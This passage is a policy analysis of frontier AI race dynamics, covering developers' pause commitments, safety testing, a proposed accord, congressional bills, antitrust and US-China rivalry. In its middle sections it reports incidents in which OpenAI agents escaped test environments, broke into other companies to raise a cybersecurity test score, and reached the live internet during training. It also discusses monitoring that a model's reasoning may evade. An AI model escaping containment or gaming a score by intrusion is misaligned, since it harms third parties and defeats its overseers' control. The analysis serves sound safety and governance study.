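Google DeepMind set a broader condition in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some precautions do much less good unless other developers take them too, and that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether they adopted similar ones.

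### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be firmer. It set out the safety and security measures the company would need at each level of capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those measures in place before reaching the next level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, removed that commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research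 (PC Gamer quotes both statements).

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a safety roadmap, risk reports with outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. It also added an appendix on competitors, which it kept in the July version. Outside readers take the appendix to mean that if Anthropic has a lead, it will delay its work as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.

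If Anthropic found a problem that took six months to fix, under the old policy it would have paused for six months, whatever its rivals did. On this reading of the new one, it would wait two months if it had a two-month lead and two weeks if it had a two-week lead, and could then continue with the problem unsolved. A developer has therefore adopted as policy something very close to the claim that close rivals shrink the leader's delay. The appendix does require more of Anthropic than many leaders would give, because Anthropic would use its whole lead for safety work if it had to, and this would be a fairly strong promise if the lead were long.

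Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is plausible but not obviously right. In Gan's model, one developer slowing down alone still lowers the chance of catastrophe about a quarter as much as a common rule does. But the developers in that model are all alike, and Anthropic worries that the ones who overtake it would be less careful. If it is right, its pause would leave the last steps before AGI to a less careful developer. Anthropic has an obvious interest in concluding that its rivals would be much less careful.

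The change also damaged trust. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers oversimplified but not wrong. Mowshowitz also writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them no longer give any weight to AI companies' promises. If a company can withdraw a promise because its rivals are close, its rivals and the public can't rely on that promise in a close race.

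### Less time for tests

Most of the evidence about shorter safety tests concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had days to do work that had once taken months. The Decoder describes reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

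OpenAI wrote in its 2025 policy framework that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. It therefore runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. It conducts slower investigations, with human experts or outside evaluators, if an internal group of its leaders asks for them.

The claims that the tests became worse and that rivals were the cause are both allegations. Automated tests might find in a week what people used to find in three months. OpenAI said its releases came faster because advances in reasoning models let it add capabilities with less training than before. Competition probably encouraged it to release them quickly, but a company with no rivals would also want to sell a better product sooner.

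Former employees have been blunter. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left later that year, described a bad equilibrium in which even a company that wants to be responsible has to worry that others will cut corners to catch up, so all of them speed up. Leike was describing what he had seen, but he blamed products rather than a particular rival, and Adler didn't identify a test that OpenAI had skipped because of one. Both men were well placed to know, though they were also explaining why they had left.

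### The July breach and the employees' letter

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

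In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a gap in the precautions it had taken before the breach. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was using frontier models internally and training them with reinforcement learning. It had not monitored every training run or test in which a model could use tools. This is better evidence than the reports of shortened tests because the company admitted it, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have monitored more if Anthropic and Google had been a year behind.

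A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), more than 1,100 people had signed by the end of July, including Amodei and several chief scientists and co-founders. They asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately, and wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

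The two companies had sounded further apart in June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments should set the rules, "not private companies acting alone". The letter combined the two positions, since its signatories wanted governments to slow the pace.

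The letter is better evidence of competitive pressure than an outsider's opinion, because the signatories work inside the race and put their names to it. But critics accused them of seeking rules that would protect their own companies, of showing off their virtue and of being naive about China. Critics also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. The usual answer is that a company that stopped alone would lose its place, which Axios called the "classic prisoner's dilemma". Yet within three weeks OpenAI announced that it had slowed down without waiting for anyone.

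### OpenAI pauses twice

OpenAI attributed the slowdown it described on August 18 to the July breach and to early evidence that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

Right after the breach, the developer had stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed its research projects one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, while staff strengthened the training environments and attacked them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, with no end date, while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

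These measures required more than two weeks. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it monitored. Staff are expected to pause the run if an alert suggests a serious breach and they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. Fortune (2026) notes one weakness: a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its real goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

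Astra also tested OpenAI's 2025 framework, in which the company had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had such a model. On August 7 it decided that Astra might be Critical. It let some Astra training and testing continue under the new security rules and kept a significant number of other projects paused, moving safety work to the new environments first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the framework was under revision. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether its new rules amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI both wrote and applied that standard.

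OpenAI's slowdown didn't lead Anthropic, its closest rival, to slow down too. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report arguing that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes this as a public split between the two companies, both of which were heading for stock market listings. Anthropic may have been right that it didn't have OpenAI's problem, since OpenAI paused partly to repair its own test environments.

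The second pause began a month later, after an agent reached the live internet and a public chatbot on September 20 during a training run that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI planned to resume only after it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the second pause in three months. The pause ended on October 1, eleven days after the incident, and covered much more of the company's work than the August pause had.

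The September incident also shows that the two-week pause, and the work around it, had not been enough to solve even a fairly ordinary security problem. In August OpenAI had described new controls to isolate risky work from the internet. Thirty-three days later a model got past its network restrictions, and OpenAI admitted that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Making a model's goals trustworthy is likely to take longer than keeping it off the internet.

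OpenAI tightened its rules afterwards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described frontier training without live internet access and with a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

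Google meanwhile kept going, at least with its products, and gave the first users access to Gemini 4 Argon by the end of September. Yet on October 27, after OpenAI had paused twice within three months, its GPT-6 Astra was only one point behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. It seems that a company can stop for a week or two with rivals this close and survive commercially, but this doesn't show whether it could stop for three months.

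How much of this time counts as safety margin is debatable. Both pauses followed a visible failure, as NASA's halt did after the Apollo 1 fire. A company whose agents break into other companies faces lawsuits, angry customers and perhaps regulators, so it has commercial reasons to stop and fix the fault. Even the fastest route to AGI probably requires a training system that doesn't keep escaping, so the time spent on repairs may not count as margin. The big run that OpenAI left on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment looks more like safety margin, because the company could presumably have started it sooner.

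### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to work that included alignment.

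*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of why he considers the delay "very substantial". Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would therefore be a large part of a typical lead. This comparison measures how much of its lead Anthropic might lose, not how much time the safety work needs.

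Delaying the run by six weeks, to January, may set Anthropic back by less than that. Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods in November and December and use what they find when the run starts. Anthropic mostly loses the help that the new model would have given them had it arrived six weeks earlier.

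Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would make research 6 percent faster than the current one does. A developer that gets the model six weeks late then loses 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress. If the new model would make research 50 percent faster, the developer would lose three weeks. Delaying a training run could therefore matter much more later on, when each model contributes more to building the next.

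Anthropic's other measure is a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, a short, voluntary version of the waiting period Amodei wants to see in law. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes both measures. Lifland expects the wait to do more than the longer training delay if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the takeoff period, because it would apply to each new frontier model. If each new model makes research 10 percent faster, each wait delays research by about 1.4 days, and ten waits delay it by about two weeks. But Anthropic has called the wait an experiment, and the pressure to drop it will grow as models become more useful for research.

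In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley objected that Anthropic's announcement did more than delay dangerous capabilities, because the company was also moving researchers to safety work. If 100 people spend six weeks on that work, they contribute 600 weeks of labour, more than eleven years for one person. Better security will also be in place before the new model's weights exist, which makes it harder to steal them and wipe out the lead.

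Still, at the rate of safety learning that Gan assumes, six weeks of real delay would cut the hazard at every later level of capability by about 11 percent, while two and a half days would cut it by less than 1 percent. The extra 100 people would have to speed up safety work a great deal to make up the difference.

On December 1, Gangwar asked whether anyone else would slow down too, and a few days later it was too early to tell. Anthropic's decision refutes the strongest version of the claim, that a developer with close rivals never gives up time unless an accident forces it to. It doesn't refute a weaker version, because with Google and OpenAI close behind on public tests, Anthropic chose a delay that, by the best available estimate, barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

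### Does a careful leader pull its rivals up?

Amodei thinks competition can also make developers safer, and calls this the "Race to the Top". He means that a company can show that a careful practice is workable and then let the market push others to copy it. He doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Other companies can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and a detailed analysis of the risks can help the public judge those companies.

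Some documents suggest that developers borrow safety practices from their rivals. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. More recently, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI appears to have copied Anthropic, though it may have been responding as much to a White House accord that had called for similar steps across the industry.

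Amodei admits that this strategy has a drawback, since leading gives a company more influence on others' safety standards but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off, because when Anthropic races to superintelligence to set an example, others copy the racing as well as the safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", so rivals who reached it would still be in great danger, and sooner. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place, where it would have less influence but would also push the frontier forward less.

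Mowshowitz has doubts about the hiring example too. Candidates who want to work at Anthropic know they need to fit its culture, so they may name a practice they think the company wants to hear about. Other companies would then overestimate how much applicants care about the practice. He still thinks the effects are usually good. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

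One developer's example can also lead others to commit to less. Mowshowitz writes that when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, people asked why anyone else should make that commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

The two sides disagree partly about how much the last months before AGI matter compared with earlier ones. Suppose that without Anthropic, the other developers would reach AGI in 36 months and take no safety margin. With Anthropic in the race, they could reach it in 30 months, but they follow its example and spend four more months on testing at the end, so AGI arrives after 34 months, two months sooner than it would have without Anthropic. If a month of safety work at the end is worth two earlier ones, though, the four late months are worth eight early ones, which is more than the six that were lost, and Amodei's strategy has worked.

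That calculation works only if rivals copy the delay. So far they have visibly copied only reports and outside evaluators, which take little time. Anthropic didn't copy OpenAI's pause in August. If developers keep copying only practices like these, the four late months of delay won't happen, and the remaining effect on the timetable is that AGI arrives six months earlier.

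## Rules and agreements within one country

A government can require every developer to accept a delay that none would accept alone. In Gan's model, developers hurry mainly because they are competing to be first, but also because of discounting and the hazard externality. A rule can weaken one of these three motives, make a month of delay more useful, or limit speed directly without changing the motives.

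### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page text sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

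- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should stop models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

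The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House's SI Force has since set December 31 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

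Gan concludes that the accord can lower the risk but won't slow the race. Audits might lead developers to put more computing power into safety, or make their safety research more productive, but each developer would still gain as much as before by arriving a month earlier. Developers would even speed up, because another month of delay would remove less danger. If safety research became twice as productive and developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 32 percent. But in the model they respond by putting 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, the most they can, and the chance falls only to 44 percent. Across the cases Gan tried, this response cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. Good audits would still be well worth having, because most of the gain remains.

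The signatories left open whether Congress should turn the four layers into law. A law would make the layers enforceable, but each company would still choose its own speed. In the model, developers wouldn't keep a voluntary pledge on speed, because each would gain by breaking it.

Gan's model doesn't cover how well the audits would work, and the companies don't have to publish the results. An auditor who reports only to a company's board can't assure rivals that the company hasn't sped up. Restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends partly on that assurance.

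### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Amodei's September plan goes further on this point by having each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei considers this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

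Evaluators shorten the time a developer can race undetected, which is why Fudenberg and Koh suggested them. Evaluators don't change the prize for coming first or the danger of a fast race. They also can't report a breach unless a developer has made a commitment it could break, and the accord contains no commitment on speed.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar David Karpf doubts that the evaluators would do even this much. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and backs them with large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will come from people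 with a stake in the company. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop Enron's fraud. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

This last worry is reasonable, since Anthropic has already stopped METR's check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. But Karpf and Amodei are closer on enforcement than they seem. In November, two months after Karpf's essay, Amodei asked for a law requiring embedded evaluators, and one of the bills now before Congress would have the government supply them. A law would solve the problem of authority, but government evaluators would still earn far less than the people they watched.

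### A legal wait before a model helps build the next one

On November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for federal law, including embedded evaluators. Parekh (2026) describes the other four in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block releases and internal training. A developer would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Capability thresholds would stop developers from training or deploying a stronger model unless safety and security had improved to match.

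The wait applies to the kind of internal use that could make the last steps before AGI so fast. If it binds every developer, each gets the same time for safety work as it would by waiting alone, but gives up much less. In Gan's model, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and only differences in arrival dates count. Suppose a developer is level with two rivals, and a series of waits delays it by four months in all. If it waits alone, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 27 percent. If all three wait, they all arrive four months later and its chance stays at 33 percent.

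Voluntary limits often include an exception that lifts them when they are most needed. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* recommends that a developer commit to advancing no faster than it safely can, unless that would mean falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. A leader two weeks ahead of such a competitor would soon be released from the commitment. Under a binding rule, the competitor has to wait too, so the leader doesn't need the exception.

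But even with a binding wait, developers still have a reason to race, because one that finishes training a week early also finishes its wait a week early. Capability thresholds could change this if a developer that reached one couldn't go on until its safety work was good enough. At that point it would gain nothing from faster capability research and would get ahead by doing better safety work. The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers in a given country build AI above a specified capability. If a law set the earliest date for such a system, a developer would gain no advantage by being ready sooner.

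Lawmakers would also have to decide what a new model must be "much more capable" than for the wait to apply. If they compare it with the developer's own previous model, the leader and the laggard both wait. If they compare it with the best model in the industry, only the leader waits, and its lead shrinks each time. A developer might also avoid the rule by dividing one large improvement into several small ones.

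Some critics think the approach is too weak. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, which the mathematician Olle Häggström calls pitifully short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, now thinks 85 is closer, and wants the car to stop. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerous capability. Six 14-day waits would then total 12 weeks, and six legally required waits of 60 to 90 days would total between a year and a year and a half. The real delay would be shorter because researchers can keep working with the older model during each wait. Lifland estimates that the legal version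 would add at most about five months.

The proposal was a few days old in early December, and an earlier episode suggests that the period it sets might be shortened. In May 2026 the White House drafted an order that gave the government 90 days to review frontier models before their release. After the industry pushed back, Trump signed a version with 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. That order covers public release, so it doesn't stop a developer from using a new model for research during the review.

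### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three serious proposals, and none of them is law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go beyond that:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
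| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Blocking a model | The government could block dangerous models | Developers would need approval before every release of an advanced model | The government could block dangerous models |
| Limiting speed | Not among its main provisions | Not among its main provisions | The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
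| Other features | No binding federal safety standards | In effect makes current White House practice into law | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm to third parties |
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |

A power to block unsafe models works like a minimum safety level, and in the 2013 race model it can raise the leader's safety well above that minimum. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader could go no higher than a safety level of 0.2 and still finish first. If the government blocks any project with a safety level below 0.5, the second team can no longer cut its precautions below that level, so the leader can use its lead to go up to almost 0.7 and still finish first. The chance of disaster then falls from 80 to about 30 percent.

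Giving a regulator the power to block unsafe models works only if it can judge safety and act before the danger arises. Under MONITOR, developers would need approval to release a model. They would have less to gain from rushing an unsafe product to market, because being refused approval would mean losing sales. But a company that was refused could still use the unreleased model to build a stronger one, unless the regulator could also block internal use. Amodei's proposal would explicitly cover internal training.

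Only the SAFE AI draft acts directly on speed, so it comes closest to the common rule in Gan's model. Its liability provision also addresses the hazard externality, since a developer that has to pay for damage to others will take that damage into account. Nobody can collect compensation after a catastrophe that kills everyone, but liability could still make developers more careful about the smaller failures that might lead to one.

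Timing is a bigger difficulty. Most of the SAFE AI measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, when AI research might already be fully automated. Congress isn't moving that fast either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

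The politics have changed quickly, however. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan, a Democrat, cosponsored it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state laws. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

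Those state laws mostly concern transparency. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. These laws may help rivals and regulators notice trouble sooner, but neither limits how fast a developer can race.

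### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

Antitrust law is one reason the companies don't simply agree to slow down. It forbids competitors to make certain agreements at their customers' expense. American courts treat agreements to fix prices or restrict output as illegal almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. A shared method for testing models would probably fall under the rule of reason, but an agreement that nobody will train a stronger model before June looks much more like a restriction on output.

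Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Even the accord, which doesn't mention speed, could raise antitrust questions because of the signatories' regular meetings to set standards, a concern Gan attributes to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Justice Department guidance under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and to work on technical standards. Under this existing law, companies could try to present a limit on research speed as a safety standard, although they would be taking a legal risk. Congress could instead exempt agreements about safety and the pace of research from antitrust law, while keeping the ban on agreements about prices and output. Gan thinks this distinction makes sense, but warns that the model can't be used to prove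 an exemption harmless. Under a common rule, customers get more computing power now and better AI models later, but because the model has no prices, it can't be used to determine whether they gain overall.

An exemption would only remove the legal obstacle. If all companies kept the agreement, their order in the race would stay the same, so a company that secretly sped up would still improve its chance of winning. Fudenberg and Koh also found that two firms might profit from agreeing to take turns racing, which would put everyone else at risk. For both reasons, an exemption would be safer if a regulator had to approve the agreed pace and check that companies kept to it.

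The simplest remedy is for the government to set the pace itself. The companies would then be obeying a law rather than making a deal with one another, so they wouldn't need an exemption. Amodei's wait and the speed limits in the SAFE AI draft would both work like this.

### Merging the projects

Merging the developers into one would end the race. In Gan's model, when there are four developers, each accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 10.6 points. The threshold falls to 8.3 points with three developers and 5.0 with two. A single developer would have no one to beat and would bear the whole industry's loss from a catastrophe, so its threshold would be only 0.25 points, the same as under a common rule.

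Gan's figures keep each developer's computing power the same as the number of developers changes, but a merged project would have the chips of all its members. By Gan's formula, if a merger of three put half of its tripled computing power into capability research, it would complete the takeoff period in about 12 and a half months instead of 18. A merger removes much of the reason to hurry but also lets the project go faster. That extra speed could be dangerous if the project's managers were overconfident or worried about a foreign rival.

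The effect of a merger also depends on which projects merge. In the 2013 race model with public information, the leader's safety level depends on its gap to the second team. If the top two teams merge, that gap widens and the leader can be more careful. If the second and third teams merge and halve the gap, the leader's safety level also halves.

The large American developers were still separate companies in December 2026. Antitrust agencies would have to examine a merger between them, and it would put enormous power in one organisation. It would also remove the rivals whose staff could notice that something was wrong. A rule that applied to all the developers would give them the same incentive to slow down as a merger, without these drawbacks, if the government could enforce it.

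### Expensive chips and subsidised safety

A government could also change the price of what developers buy, for example by taxing computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. When the developers are alike, more expensive computing power makes them safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Suppose that halving a developer's chips halves its system's performance but reduces its safety work by only 30 percent. The weaker system has then received more safety work relative to its performance. If safety work falls more than performance does, the tax makes developers less safe.

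Gan's assumptions favour such a tax, because in that model safety knowledge doesn't depend on a developer's total computing power. If a tax halved everyone's chips and developers kept the same split between research and customers, the takeoff period would last about 22 months instead of 18. But developers would change the split. If they took chips away from customers and raised the share for research from 50 to 95 percent, the tax would delay them by only about nine days. This result is extreme because Gan's developers lose nothing by abandoning their customers. Real companies need that revenue, so the true delay would probably be between nine days and four months. Still, the result shows that a tax on all computing power is a poor way to slow research in particular.

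A subsidy for safety makes precautions cheaper but leaves the prize for winning as large as before, so it has the same weakness as audits. If it doubled the computing power that each developer spends on safety, from 5 to 10 percent, then Gan's developers would raise their research share from 50 to 59 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent. (A windfall clause, by contrast, reduces the prize.)

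Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more productive developer is often safer than giving the same amount to its competitors, since a developer that is well ahead can take more precautions. They also find that subsidising a developer that is only slightly more concerned about safety than its rivals often reduces safety. So a government shouldn't assume that paying the most responsible company will help. Amodei's five principles include neither taxes on computing power nor subsidies for safety.

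### Who gains from the rules

Many critics suspect that the companies want these rules for their own benefit. According to Axios (*AI leaders beg*, December 2026), the venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. A large company can easily pay for audits and licences that a newcomer may not be able to afford, so strict rules can protect the companies that asked for them.

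Supporters can reply that the proposed rules apply only near the frontier. Parekh notes that Amodei's framework covers only companies at or close to it, and the original FRONTIER Act also set requirements according to a developer's size. A small company would therefore face few extra costs until it became a serious competitor, when the rules could well hold it back. In Gan's model, fewer competitors mean less danger, so a rule that holds back new competitors could both protect the incumbents' profits and make the race safer. Whether the public should accept that trade-off depends on how large the danger is and whether the government controls how the incumbents use their position.

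Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking the company public. Scientific American reports similar suspicions about Anthropic's call in June for the option of a pause, which came days after the company confidentially filed for its stock market listing. A rule that slows everyone equally keeps the leader in first place, so Amodei's proposals suit Anthropic. But almost any common rule would do the same for whoever was ahead, and a leader is unlikely to support a rule that would make it lose first place.

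A company's support for a rule is more convincing if it continues after others have written the details. Karpf therefore wants the industry to have less influence over those details. He agrees with Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. This would be quicker than waiting for Congress, but like the SAFE AI draft's liability provision, it would help only with harms that leave someone able to sue and someone able to pay.

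The most common objection to domestic rules is that they would let China take the lead. How serious this is depends on how long the rules would delay American companies. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most. A five-month legal delay would fit within that, but at the low end it would leave a lead of only one month. Gan's full common rule would add more than four years, which no country could impose on its own companies alone without being overtaken.

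Even so, there is a case for starting with domestic rules. *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American government could already require companies to slow down "with essentially no further preparation", as quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international restraint, but less so about domestic regulation. Domestic rules can keep American companies from using up the national lead by racing one another. Once that lead is gone, the government faces the same choice as a single developer whose rival has caught up.

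## Rivalry between the United States and China

A law that slows only American developers uses up the American lead over China, and the months it uses are no longer available for a later delay. If both countries wait, the lead stays the same.

If American developers paused, their lead might last somewhat longer than its present length suggests. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, for example by distillation, so they would have less to copy. If the pause slowed them by a third, they would need thirteen and a half months to close a nine-month gap. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would shrink as the Chinese developers caught up.

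To gain more time than that, some people want to lengthen the lead, some want both countries to agree to slow down, and some want each country to threaten the other's most dangerous projects. Critics of racing think the United States shouldn't try to beat China to AGI at all.

### Keeping a lead to spend on safety

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for staying well ahead of China in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage". He also expected AI systems to do the research in the last steps, which would make those steps very fast and a close race very dangerous. He argued that with a lead of a year or two, the United States could stop for some months to solve a safety problem. He therefore wanted American companies to guard their models and methods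 against Chinese spies, and expected the government to take over the effort eventually. Once the United States was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the benefits if China gave up the race.

Aschenbrenner accepted that close rivals shorten the delay a leader can afford, and concluded that the United States should keep a large lead over China. But a large lead makes a delay possible without guaranteeing one. The Manhattan Project was about four years ahead by 1945 and never slowed down, and a government that had justified its AI project by the Chinese threat might also find it hard to stop.

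*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) traces the idea of an American national project to Aschenbrenner and Amodei, though it concedes that it may have misrepresented other people's positions. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt. It says that for the project to succeed, the United States would need to keep its lead, avoid a war, keep control of its own AI systems, turn better AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else, and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power at home. MIRI's researchers rate the risk of losing control as high in this scenario because the project would still be racing.

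Amodei is now more cautious. His September plan calls for outside evaluators, a pace governed by democratic governments and industry, and a US effort to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He still insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Export controls make it easier for him to hold that view while supporting pacing, because they can restore some of the lead that pacing uses up.

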